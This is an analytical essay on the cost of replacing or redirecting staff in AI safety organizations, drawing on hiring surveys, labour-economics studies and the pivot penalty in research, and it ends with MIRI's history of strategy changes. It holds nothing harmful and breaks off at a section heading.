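According to MATS's interviewees, the main limit on growth in technical organizations is the number of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organization with money to hire may still be unable to hire quickly. It therefore looks for people who need little supervision, can choose their own research problems, and will be useful almost immediately.

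BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the employers want people with a strong record, often from outside the field, who can "hit the ground running". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of publications on the subject by organizations and individuals, also concludes that senior researchers are scarcer than junior ones, and adds that research managers are particularly hard to find. However, its author warns that the review relies heavily on MATS, so it is not independent confirmation.

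A survey by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, suggests that H is lower for many jobs outside technical research. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that one to three years of relevant experience is often enough, and that several respondents thought a short course or fellowship could supply the necessary knowledge of AI safety. Respondents had the most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field, and technical researchers were not on the list. But the respondents who thought a course could be enough explicitly excluded technical research posts, so the survey conflicts with MATS's account less than it first appears to.

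All three organizations help people find work in the field, so they have some interest in describing its hiring problems as ones they can solve. MATS's main finding, that employers cannot absorb the many junior researchers it trains, is more credible because MATS gains little by reporting it.

A payroll calculation underestimates H because supervision is scarce. If the organization already has more promising juniors than it can supervise, the replacement takes a place that one of them could have had.

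### Tacit knowledge and research taste

New researchers need supervision partly because nobody can write down everything they have to learn. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working with those who have it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how this knowledge spreads among physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, and other laboratories in North America and Britain set out to copy it. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

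The journals described the laser well, but the only people who got one to work had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the others had missed. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would be too high. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode and built the same thing. People who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

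Once someone has noticed the problem with the wire, they can warn the next builder in a single sentence, so better documentation could shorten this part of a newcomer's training. But Collins argued that all knowledge, even algebra, depends partly on rules that may be impossible to state, and that learning them is more like learning a language than collecting facts.

The nearest counterpart in AI safety is research taste, a term MATS's interviewees used for the ability to spot promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size, and set priorities without constant guidance. They considered it perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. According to yams and colleagues, experimenters acquire it by running many experiments and following the field's debates, while conceptual researchers need to read widely and argue regularly with other experts. Neither route is reliable,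 and some experimenters never become able to lead a team.

It is also much harder to check whether someone has research taste than whether they can build a laser. Collins could easily tell who had learned to build a laser, because a working one made the laboratory wall smoke. But he found that physicists could not agree on whether any gravitational-wave detector worked, because they did not know whether it ought to be detecting anything. Employers who hire researchers to find promising directions in AI safety have a similar problem, since it may take years to learn whether a direction was promising, and experts disagree in the meantime. This is probably a large part of why employers rely so heavily on trusted colleagues' opinions.

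The most important unknown in H is how long it takes to learn all this. None of the AI safety interviews or surveys gives a figure for how long a new researcher takes to become fully productive. The closest is from yams and colleagues, who write that experimenters hired from outside the field can need "six months or more of upskilling" to gain the domain knowledge they lack. Even then, they may still be slower than their colleagues. They add that it usually takes years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, which is why MATS mostly selects people who already have about 90 percent of what they need. Someone who moves from one AI safety group to another should need far less time. For operations and management jobs, some employers think an experienced outsider can learn enough about the field in weeks. Others doubt it, especially for people who will manage research.

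### A rough total

The table shows how H adds up for two lengths of ramp-up, the period between a new hire's start and full productivity. The figures are illustrative and based on the assumptions that a trained researcher's work is worth $18,000 a month, that a new hire's output rises steadily from zero to that level, and that a supervisor spends four hours a week on the new hire during ramp-up. Senior time is valued at $200 an hour and other staff time at $100.

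| Part of H | Six-month ramp-up | Twelve-month ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| Search (60 hours of staff time) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Selection (50 hours of senior time) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Supervision | $21,000 | $42,000 |
| Lost output | $54,000 | $108,000 |
| Total | $91,000 | $166,000 |

The $120,000 in the worked example corresponds to a ramp-up of about eight months. If the release cost and monthly loss stayed the same, the break-even slump would be 11 months for the shorter ramp-up and nearly 19 for the longer one. An organization therefore needs to know how long its new researchers take to become productive before it can say whether to keep someone through a 15-month slump.

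The six-month total also depends on the value of senior time, rising from $91,000 at $200 an hour to $137,000 at $500 an hour. Search has little effect, since spending twice as long reading applications would raise H by only $6,000.

The two totals, 26 and 48 weeks of pay, are well above the Swiss averages. Most of the difference comes from assuming a long ramp-up, so the comparison does not show that AI safety researchers cost more to replace.

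### When a colleague dies

Surveys of hiring costs capture only the costs that employers notice. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, inferred the cost from how firms behaved after losing someone. Using German social security records, they compared about 34,000 small firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had died. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years.

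After a worker died, the remaining workers earned about 0.6 percent more in the following year and were more likely to stay. The increases were concentrated among people in the same occupation as the worker who died. If a firm could easily hire someone just as good, a death would not affect the other workers' pay. Jäger and colleagues conclude that firms were paying to keep people who had become harder to do without. They doubt that the survivors wanted more money to stay at a sadder or more dangerous workplace, because in that case more of them should have left.

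To turn the raises into a replacement cost, they used a model in which a firm can either pay existing workers more to stay or spend money on hiring. It does both until an extra worker costs the same either way. The premium that existing workers earn over the market wage is then

η/(1 + η) × the cost of one more hire

where η measures how strongly the chance of staying responds to the premium. Jäger and colleagues estimate η at 0.3 to 0.4, which makes the premium about a quarter of the hiring cost. A firm that pays €10,000 above the market wage would thus face a cost of around €40,000 to hire one more person.

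Estimates of the replacement cost range from 65 to 278 percent of a year's pay. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra earnings came from longer hours. A simpler calculation puts the cost at roughly a year's salary. Over five years, firms paid each remaining worker €534 more and gained 0.022 years of extra work from each, or about €24,300 per extra year of work.

For the researcher in the example, 65 to 278 percent of annual pay would be $117,000 to $500,000. AI safety organizations may be toward the top of this range, because the effects were strongest at the smallest firms and replacement costs were about twice as high where few workers nearby had the right skills. But a researcher who is about to leave, unlike one who dies unexpectedly, can explain unfinished work to colleagues. The German workers were also mostly in ordinary jobs, with average earnings of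 about €27,000, and the estimates are sensitive to the model. One version gives a replacement cost of 440 percent of annual pay, but also a market wage of minus €63,000. The lower half of the range seems a more reasonable guide for a planned release, and it includes both the $120,000 in the worked example and the $166,000 in the table.

The study also found that when a manager or highly skilled specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work was less valuable without that person. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) looked for a similar effect in science. It followed the medical school coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly while still active, a sample of 5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent relative to that of similar scientists who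 had not lost a collaborator this way, and it did not recover.

Output fell more for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It fell no more for those whose star had been well connected to funders, so what coauthors lost was probably the star's ideas rather than help with funding. Each star had an average of 47 coauthors in the data, so a loss of 5 to 8 percent per coauthor adds up to the output of two to four typical coauthors.

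Few AI safety researchers are as eminent as these scientists, and the study covers established faculty members in different laboratories, not the junior staff whom a senior researcher supervises daily. It also covers only permanent departures. A researcher who moves to another AI safety group can still exchange ideas with former colleagues, and Azoulay and colleagues found that closeness in ideas mattered more than physical proximity. This part of the loss should therefore be largest when an organization lets go of a senior person who then leaves the field.

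### Competition from AI companies

AI companies recruit many of the same researchers as nonprofit groups. BlueDot notes that the organizations it interviewed, all with fewer than 50 people, cannot match the salaries of big technology companies and look for applicants who care about more than pay. Neither BlueDot's survey nor any of the others includes figures for the pay gap.

Competition raises w, which weakens the case for keeping a researcher through a slump. If a rival offer forces the organization in the example to increase the researcher's cost from $15,000 to $18,000 a month, the monthly loss during a slump rises from $10,000 to $13,000, and the break-even slump shortens from 14 months to less than 11. Competition presumably raises H as well, because a replacement would also demand higher pay and be harder to find, but H would have to rise by $42,000 to bring the break-even slump back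 to 14 months.

Second, trained people are more likely to leave. Spread over five years, the $120,000 cost of hiring and training comes to $2,000 a month. If the organization expects the researcher to leave for an AI company after two years, it comes to $5,000 a month. Ignoring interest, the researcher's work would then have to be worth at least $20,000 a month, instead of $17,000, to justify the hire.

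This gives small organizations another reason to look for people who are already trained. Donor-funded fellowships cover some of the cost of training.

AI companies can fill some safety jobs more easily than small nonprofits can. MATS distinguishes the companies' safety researchers from the engineers who build safety measures into products, a job that people cannot learn outside such a company. These engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at tasks such as coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, who already know the systems and need less time to become useful, while a nonprofit with ten employees has no such staff to draw on. However, MATS found that internal headcount limits kept some large organizations from hiring even when they had the capacity to take on more people.

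### Scarcity or caution

When 670 people apply for one post, it is reasonable to doubt that staff are hard to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some take fewer people than they have room for. By the estimates given earlier, the field employs perhaps 1,400 people and adds fewer than 300 posts a year, or about one for every seven to nine new fellows. The comparison is rough, because some people complete more than one fellowship and some posts open up when staff leave. But even if the field is twice as large as estimated, trained applicants far outnumber jobs.

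On this view, employers are too cautious. Some prefer to leave a post empty for months rather than risk a bad hire, and one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. An organization that insists on near certainty will find few suitable people, however many apply. Its H would then be partly a result of its own standards, and it could reduce H by lowering them a little instead of keeping researchers it does not need.

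AI safety organizations have plenty of applicants but limited capacity to assess and supervise them. More applicants do not help an organization whose senior researchers already supervise as many people as they can. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that reviewers at popular fellowships have very little time for each application, and that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Even careful organizations will therefore reject some good candidates and make some bad hires.

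How careful an employer should be depends on what a bad hire costs. Suppose each attempt to fill a post costs A and fails with probability m, and that after a failure the organization pays the release cost, F, and starts again. The expected cost of filling the post is

(A + mF)/(1 − m)

With A at $91,000, F at $20,000 and a failure rate of one in five, this comes to $119,000. If the organization spent another 50 hours of senior time, worth $10,000, on assessing candidates, and this halved the failure rate to 10 percent, the expected cost would fall to $114,000. If the rate fell only to 15 percent, the expected cost would rise to $122,000. No AI safety organization has published its failure rate, let alone how the rate changes with an extra interview, so nobody can say whether more assessment would save most employers money.

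The reply is fairly convincing for junior technical researchers, who need the most supervision. It is a weaker defense of very long hiring processes. If organizations lack senior people's time, an eight-stage process is an odd use of it, and it is hard to see why choosing the manager of a small team should take eight months. Both explanations are probably partly true. For H, it matters which one applies to a particular post, because an organization can shorten its hiring process within weeks but may need years to develop another supervisor.

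### Whether AI tools make new people productive sooner

MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. The tools could shorten ramp-up by explaining an unfamiliar codebase and doing much of the routine programming that new people are slow at. But experienced engineers notice and correct the AI's bad designs, while junior engineers often accepted them and left colleagues to rewrite the work later. If the interviewees are right, the tools widen the gap between new and experienced researchers, which raises the cost of replacing an experienced one.

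These are managers' impressions from late 2025, and the tools have improved since. Better tools make fewer design mistakes for junior engineers to miss, so this disadvantage may be shrinking. None of the interviews or surveys compares how quickly new hires become productive with and without AI.

The interviewees also expected that within two to five years, organizations would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste and the judgment to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organizations expected researchers who create new directions to become more valuable within two years, though few organizations in the 2024 interviews had wanted more of them. If the forecast is right, H will fall for researchers who mainly run experiments, since AI can do more of their work, and rise for those who decide which experiments are worth running.

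It is less clear where the second group will come from. Experimenters have traditionally developed taste by running many experiments themselves. When AI agents run the experiments, a junior researcher could see many more results in a year and learn faster, or could approve the agents' choices without learning much.

Rapid changes in tools also reduce the benefit of keeping someone through a slump. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years. Suppose the researcher in the example spends the slump on other useful work, then works at half of normal output for two months while catching up with new tools and methods. The lost work would cost $18,000 and reduce the break-even slump from 28 months to about 24.

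## What is lost when people move between technical, governance and communications work

The worked example assumed that a researcher who moved to the policy team would do work worth $10,000 a month. The real value depends on how much of the researcher's knowledge is useful in policy work. The same uncertainty affects a staffing pivot, a change in how an organization divides its staff between technical, governance and communications work. After a pivot, people may need months or years to become good at their new jobs.

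### Skills tied to an employer, a field or a task

Some of what a researcher knows is useful only to their current employer, such as how the in-house software works and whose approval a project needs. Other knowledge is useful anywhere in the same field, such as which interpretability methods have already failed. Researchers also have skills that many jobs use, such as programming, checking an argument or explaining a result. A researcher who moves to a rival laboratory can no longer use the knowledge specific to their old employer, but keeps the rest. One who moves to their current employer's policy team still knows the organization, but has little use for much of the field knowledge and uses only the skills that policy work needs.

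Economists used to assume that skills were either useful everywhere or lost in a move. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How General Is Human Capital?*, treated each occupation as a mixture of tasks instead, and found that skills carry over better than earlier research had supposed. They also found that people who change occupations mostly move to ones with similar tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg's 2008 draft of the article describes the method in detail. German surveys asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they did at work, including repairing, selling, teaching and planning. The distance between two occupations is then

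1 − Σqⱼq′ⱼ / √(Σqⱼ² × Σq′ⱼ²)

where qⱼ and q′ⱼ are the shares of workers in the two occupations who do task j. The distance is 0 if both occupations use the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Printers and paper-mill workers are 0.002 apart. Bankers and unskilled construction workers are the furthest apart, at about 0.93.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001. They estimate that a university graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation takes a pay cut of 12.3 percent when moving to a similar occupation and 30.1 percent when moving to a distant one. They count a move as similar if it covers a shorter distance than 90 percent of the moves people made, and as distant if it covers a longer distance than 90 percent of them.

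If the value of work fell by the same percentages, a researcher whose work was worth $18,000 a month would produce about $15,800 a month after a short move and $12,600 after a long one. The worked example uses $10,000, a drop of 44 percent, which is somewhat pessimistic by this standard. But the German estimates are a lower bound, because they leave out the loss of a job that suited the worker particularly well. People looking for work can also turn down jobs they would be bad at, while an organization that needs policy staff has to fill those particular posts.

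### The pivot penalty

Pay is a crude measure of what researchers lose when they change subjects. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues measured the effect on the research itself. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its authors had cited in earlier work. The size of the pivot is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. They calculated it for 25.8 million papers, and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year.

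Hill and colleagues found that 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. They call this fall in impact the pivot penalty. They found it in nearly every field of science and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Part of the gap could arise because researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to pivot, and they might have written little-cited papers whatever they worked on. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher, and found that the penalty was smaller but did not disappear.

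They also looked for events that pushed researchers out of an area for reasons unrelated to their ability. One such event is a retraction, which affects scientists who had built on the paper but had not helped write it. Afterward, these scientists moved further from their earlier work than comparable researchers did, and the impact of their papers fell.

The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than other papers, as one would expect given the urgent demand for answers, but their impact was lower when the authors' earlier work was further from the subject. This is probably the closest parallel to a staffing pivot, because an AI safety organization usually changes direction when it believes the new work is in greater demand. High demand can make the move worthwhile even though the people who move do the work less well than specialists would.

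Giving staff more support may not protect them from the penalty, which persisted in larger teams, in teams with new co-authors, and in funded research. The result for new co-authors is the most surprising, because they could bring the expertise that the others lack. But teams do not form at random, so this evidence cannot rule out that a well-chosen collaborator helps.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data but thought it paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Both points affect how to interpret the size of the penalty. If unfamiliar work takes longer to gain recognition, early citation counts will undervalue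 it, and a researcher can begin citing different journals without changing subject very much.

### Early moves and moves in a changing field

Hill and colleagues attribute the penalty partly to the expertise, reputation and contacts that established researchers leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether early-career researchers, who have less to leave behind, avoid the penalty. It uses 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American university. In 38.5 percent of applications, the program was in a different subject from the applicant's last degree.

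The average change of subject still lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent, after allowing for grades, test scores and other differences. Students who had changed subjects also took longer to finish, with a graduation rate at any given time about 11 percent lower. But they published about as many papers as other students, and those papers were cited about as often.

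This suggests that early-career staff who change subjects may need extra time but can eventually do equally good work. The students were a select group, however, since the university had turned away most applicants. Doctoral students also have years to catch up, which an organization facing a legislative deadline cannot give its staff.

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether a reference from someone in the new subject helped. Their main estimate implies that it removed about three-quarters of the admission penalty. This result was not statistically significant, but it was with their two other measures of distance. Such a reference mostly helps someone gain entry and is less informative about how well they will do the work.

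Staying in the same area can also be a disadvantage if a field changes quickly. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the shift to deep learning (neural networks with many layers), which spread quickly after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but after the shift those papers had less impact. Already successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. Most researchers changed their work moderately, even though those who changed more had more impact per paper.

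These results are compatible with the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues measured the average penalty for moving, across all of science and over many years. Bao and colleagues studied a period when the old expertise was losing value fast, so the penalty for staying was unusually high. They also found that people who stayed remained productive. This makes the problem hard for a manager to notice, because a team may publish steadily for several years after its line of research has stopped being important.

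### How much money it takes to redirect a scientist

A researcher may also be unwilling to move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, using data on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it wants studied. Myers measured how similar each of these calls was to each scientist's past publications, and looked at who applied. Of about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls, roughly one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

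Similarity to their past work mattered much more to scientists than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. To make a scientist as willing to work on a topic one standard deviation less similar to their past work, the NIH would have had to offer about four times as much expected funding. A draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) puts the increase at $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), give the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10 percent more money would change the similarity of a scientist's work by only about 1 percent.

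One standard deviation is a small change. In an example from Myers's online appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would test a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. Someone outside the field might not notice the change in direction.

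These sums don't show what an AI safety organization would have to pay. Grant money mostly buys equipment and staff, and scientists cannot keep it for themselves. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an AI safety researcher who changes topic may need little more than new reading material. But his estimates also reflect scientists' preferences and the limits of what they know, and both would matter in AI safety too. An employer can order a change, whereas the NIH can only encourage one, but the employee can then resign, and the organization would still have to pay the replacement cost, H.

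People who choose to move may do well, however. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive. This gives an organization a reason to ask for volunteers before reassigning anyone. He also found that scientists who changed direction tended to stay with the new one. That helps an organization making a permanent change, but it is a drawback for one that hopes to get its interpretability researchers back when the slump ends.

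### When a weaker paper is worth more

An organization may still be right to move people despite a large pivot penalty, if success in the new work is valuable enough. Suppose a researcher has a 7.4 percent chance of a hit with a paper on a familiar question and a 2.2 percent chance with one on a distant question. If a hit on the familiar question is worth $100,000 to the organization, that paper has an expected value of $7,400. The paper on the distant question has a higher expected value only if a hit there is worth more than about $336,000, or 3.4 times as much.

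That is probably too strict, because some of the gap comes from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't. If half of it does, to take an illustrative figure, the researcher's chance of a hit on the distant question is 4.8 percent, and a hit there needs to be worth only about 1.5 times as much. Leaders who change an organization's strategy usually think the new work is several times as valuable as the old, so the penalty should not stop them. If they think it is only 50 percent more valuable, they should want better evidence.

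Citations are also only a proxy for what AI safety organizations want. A technical paper can prevent harm if one engineering team reads it, and a policy memo may succeed without being cited. Hits are also rare by definition. Much governance and communications work has to be accurate and on time but doesn't have to be in the top 5 percent, so a competent newcomer may lose less there than in research.

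The penalty is also a poor upper limit, because every pivot in the data ends in a research paper or a patent. An interpretability researcher who starts lobbying legislators changes nearly all of their daily tasks as well as their subject, so the penalty should be larger. However, the distance that Hill and colleagues measure shrinks with each paper someone writes in a new area. Some of the penalty is therefore probably ramp-up, and a researcher who stays in the new area should recover at least part of it.

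### From technical work to governance

Technical researchers who move to governance keep their understanding of how AI models work. They can judge whether a proposed safety test would detect anything, and notice when a company's description of its system leaves out something important. They can also read new research without waiting for someone to summarize it.

Technical people who move into governance work often know little about government. MATS Research's interviewees considered this the main skills gap in governance. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have. They could learn these facts from a textbook, but much of the other knowledge they need is tacit. For example, an experienced legislative aide can tell whether a bill has a real chance of passing this year, who could quietly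 block it, and when an amendment would arrive too late to matter. The interviewees thought people have to learn this through mentoring and internships in government.

Governance work is also largely explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. People who do well at it can build relationships with those who disagree with them, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating procedures. According to MATS, these social skills distinguished successful candidates from others with equally strong analytical ability. A researcher who has spent years looking for correct answers may find it hard to support a bill with serious flaws.

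The interviewees thought that placing people in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies was far more valuable training than having them complete a policy project on their own. An employer therefore cannot do much of this training in-house, and may get no work from the researcher during a placement. In the worked example, reassigning the researcher through a 24-month slump saves $20,000. The researcher is assumed to produce $10,000 of policy work a month, so two months without any output would cancel that saving.

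Building relationships takes longer than acquiring knowledge. Relationships are also personal, so a researcher who joins the policy team does not automatically inherit a colleague's contacts. Some contacts lose their influence after an election. Trust across party lines is particularly hard to pass on.

Location and citizenship can rule out a career move. A researcher can study a language model from almost any city, but someone who needs to meet legislators regularly has to live near them. Most US federal civil-service jobs are open only to citizens, as are nearly all security clearances, and the European Union's institutions mostly recruit citizens of member states. Many technical researchers work outside their home countries. They can still write policy research for a think tank, but may be unable to take the government placement that would teach them the most. These limits may help explain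 why employers had trouble finding European citizens who knew the field.

MATS's few governance interviews mostly concern the United States and describe job candidates. Nobody seems to have tracked how long technical staff who moved to governance took to become useful.

### Why technical governance is a shorter move

Technical governance is policy research that needs technical skill. For example, if two countries agreed to limit the training of large AI models, each would want to verify how the other was using its AI chips. Someone would have to work out what a chip could record about its own use, how an operator might falsify the record, and what an inspector would need to see. A technical researcher already has much of the skill this work requires.

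Gathmann and Schönberg's formula gives a rough way to compare the moves. The percentages in this table are illustrative guesses at the share of people in each job who regularly do each kind of task.

| Job | Technical analysis | Writing for non-specialists | Meeting and persuading outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Technical governance | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Policy advocacy | 20% | 80% | 90% |
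| Communications | 10% | 100% | 60% |

With these figures, technical research is at a distance of 0.09 from technical governance, 0.56 from policy advocacy and 0.60 from communications. Technical governance is 0.27 from policy advocacy, so researchers could also move into advocacy by way of technical governance. Different guesses would change the distances, and they can't be compared with the German ones because they cover only three kinds of task. But the order would stay the same under most plausible figures, because technical governance is the only one of the three new jobs in which most people still do technical analysis every week.

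The work also usually ends in a report, so the researcher's habits of planning a study and checking its results remain useful. Colleagues with better contacts can take the report to officials. The researcher may not have to move to a capital city or change citizenship, although some projects need access to restricted information.

Technical researchers who move into governance mainly still have to learn which questions are worth answering. They can easily design a verification scheme that is technically elegant but that no government would accept, because it would expose military secrets or require inspectors whom no agency employs. A colleague who knows the institutions could point this out in an afternoon, but without one, the researchers may not find out until they have finished the report.

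### Moves into communications

There is hardly any evidence on moves into communications. None of the interviews or surveys of AI safety employers compares communications staff who came from research with those who came from journalism or campaigning, so what follows is inferred from what the work involves.

A technical researcher who moves into communications brings credibility and accuracy. Journalists want to speak to someone who has run the experiment, and a researcher can stop a press release from claiming more than the results show. But the researcher has to learn to write for people who may read only the first two paragraphs, to answer a reporter within the hour, and to choose one point when there are six worth making. Useful research habits, such as stating every qualification, can bury the message. The researcher also needs press contacts and perhaps experience running a campaign.

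Moving a researcher into communications work leaves expensive skills unused. As an illustration, if the organization pays the researcher $15,000 a month and could hire an experienced press officer for $9,000, the researcher would have to be worth $6,000 a month more than the press officer in that role. That might be true of a well-known scientist who gives interviews, but it is unlikely to be true of someone who writes newsletters.

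A manager can learn within a week or two whether a researcher has any talent for communications work by asking them to write an opinion piece or explain a result on camera. Judging whether the work changes anyone's mind takes much longer, and even experienced campaigners may not know.

Moving from governance to communications should be easier. In the table's illustrative figures, policy advocacy and communications are only 0.05 apart. Policy staff already write for non-specialists, know the arguments on each side, and can tell which public demands a legislature could meet. They have to learn to work with journalists and to reach a large audience that has not asked for a briefing.

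The distance is small, but the formula counts only tasks and leaves out the valuable governance relationships that a move into public campaigning can destroy. An official may speak frankly to a policy specialist on the understanding that the conversation is private. If the specialist then appears in a campaign attacking the official's department, the official may stop talking to the whole organization.

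### Moves in the other direction

Gathmann and Schönberg's measure gives the same distance between two occupations in both directions, but a move may be harder in one direction than the other. A policy specialist who wants to do interpretability research has to learn mathematics, programming and experimental method before starting on the field's literature. The estimate by yams and colleagues of six months or more of additional training was for experimenters from outside the field, most of whom could presumably program already. Someone who can't program would need considerably longer. AI agents now write much of the code, which removes one obstacle, but a newcomer still has to recognize when a result is an artifact, and research taste takes longer to develop than programming skill.

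Policy specialists who move into technical work can bring knowledge of which results governments could use. That knowledge is more likely to be valuable in technical governance or research management than in running experiments. Communications staff have even more to learn to do technical work, since they seldom do technical analysis.

Moving from communications to governance is more realistic. A former journalist can already question experts, write clearly and meet deadlines, and may know some politicians. They still have to learn in detail how laws and regulations work, and to be discreet where they used to seek attention. Officials may take some time to trust that they have changed. They also face the same citizenship and location limits as technical researchers.

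Evidence from other jobs is easy to misread, but it suggests that the effect of changing occupations depends on whether the new job requires more or less skill. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, describes a study of workers who lost their jobs and changed occupations. Those who moved to jobs requiring more skills caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs were still behind after 15. People who could no longer use many of their old skills lost the most.

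This is only weak evidence for moving policy staff into technical research. The workers who moved up were those employers were willing to hire for more demanding jobs, so we can infer little from their success about how a typical policy specialist would manage in a laboratory. It is better evidence against moving researchers into routine communications, because the loss from unused skills does not depend on whether the worker can learn.

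Moving into technical work from governance or communications should be easiest for former researchers, who have to catch up with new tools and results but do not have to start from scratch. The longer they spend away, the more they have to catch up with, and Myers's results suggest that some will no longer want to return.

### Hiring experts instead of redirecting staff

If people lose so much when they change fields, an organization might do better to hire experts in the new work and lay off the staff it no longer needs. The argument is stronger for roles that need government experience, because a short course can teach a former legislative aide the basics of AI safety but cannot teach a researcher to be a legislative aide.

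The illustrative figures in the table of hiring costs are based on a fully trained person's work being worth $18,000 a month. If a policy expert would take six months to become fully productive and the researcher would take 12, hiring the expert costs $91,000 and releasing the researcher costs another $20,000, for a total of $111,000. Redirecting the researcher avoids the costs of search, selection and release, but costs $108,000 in lost output and $42,000 in supervision, for a total of $150,000, which is $39,000 more than hiring the expert and releasing the researcher.

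However, the organization may later want the researcher back in the old job. If it has released them, refilling that post will cost $120,000. Redirecting the researcher is therefore cheaper if the chance of needing them back is more than about one in three. If their policy work also stayed 10 percent less valuable than the expert's for a year after training, that chance would have to be more than about one in two.

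Redirecting the researcher to technical governance, by contrast, could cost less than hiring someone new. If the researcher needed only six months to learn the work, the move would cost $75,000, which is $36,000 less than hiring, even if the old job never came back. This assumes that a new hire would take as long to become productive, which favors redirecting the researcher if the organization can find someone who already does technical governance. Such people are probably scarce, because the work requires both technical skill and some knowledge of government.

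## How MIRI and other organizations changed their staff

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, moved from technical research to policy and communications, it had to choose between redirecting its researchers and hiring other people. This is probably the best-documented staffing change in AI safety, because MIRI has published its reasons, its spending and some details about who left.

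MIRI had changed course several times before, according to its January 2024 strategy update. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, the problem of making such a system do what people intend. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about AI risk. In 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on questions such as when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe.

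### The research push that failed

In 2017, MIRI shifted its main effort to a new, more engineering-heavy research program and kept much of the work private. It changed course again in 2020. Nate Soares, who ran the organization at the time, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

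MIRI had no new program to move people into. Some researchers left because the organization was turning away from the work that suited them best. Some tried to rescue the 2017 program, since many people at MIRI, including Soares, still saw some promise in the theory. Others started different experiments. MIRI planned to keep using its "strong pool of talent" while it looked for a better direction.

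The search took up most of 2021 and 2022. During those years, MIRI supported both the 2017 program and agent foundations on a smaller scale, while its leaders wrote up their views and debated them with other researchers. MIRI did not try to expand the agent foundations team, which stayed the same size.

MIRI's annual spending fell 30 percent, from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022 (MIRI, 2025). But the 2020 figure includes the cost of relocating staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. MIRI had originally expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and its 2022 spending was about 20 percent below that.

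MIRI was under little financial pressure to cut further. The forum user Roko reported in *What is MIRI currently doing?* (2024) that it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. The payroll figure may leave out contractors. The assets would have covered nearly four years at the 2022 rate of spending.

### The turn to policy and communications

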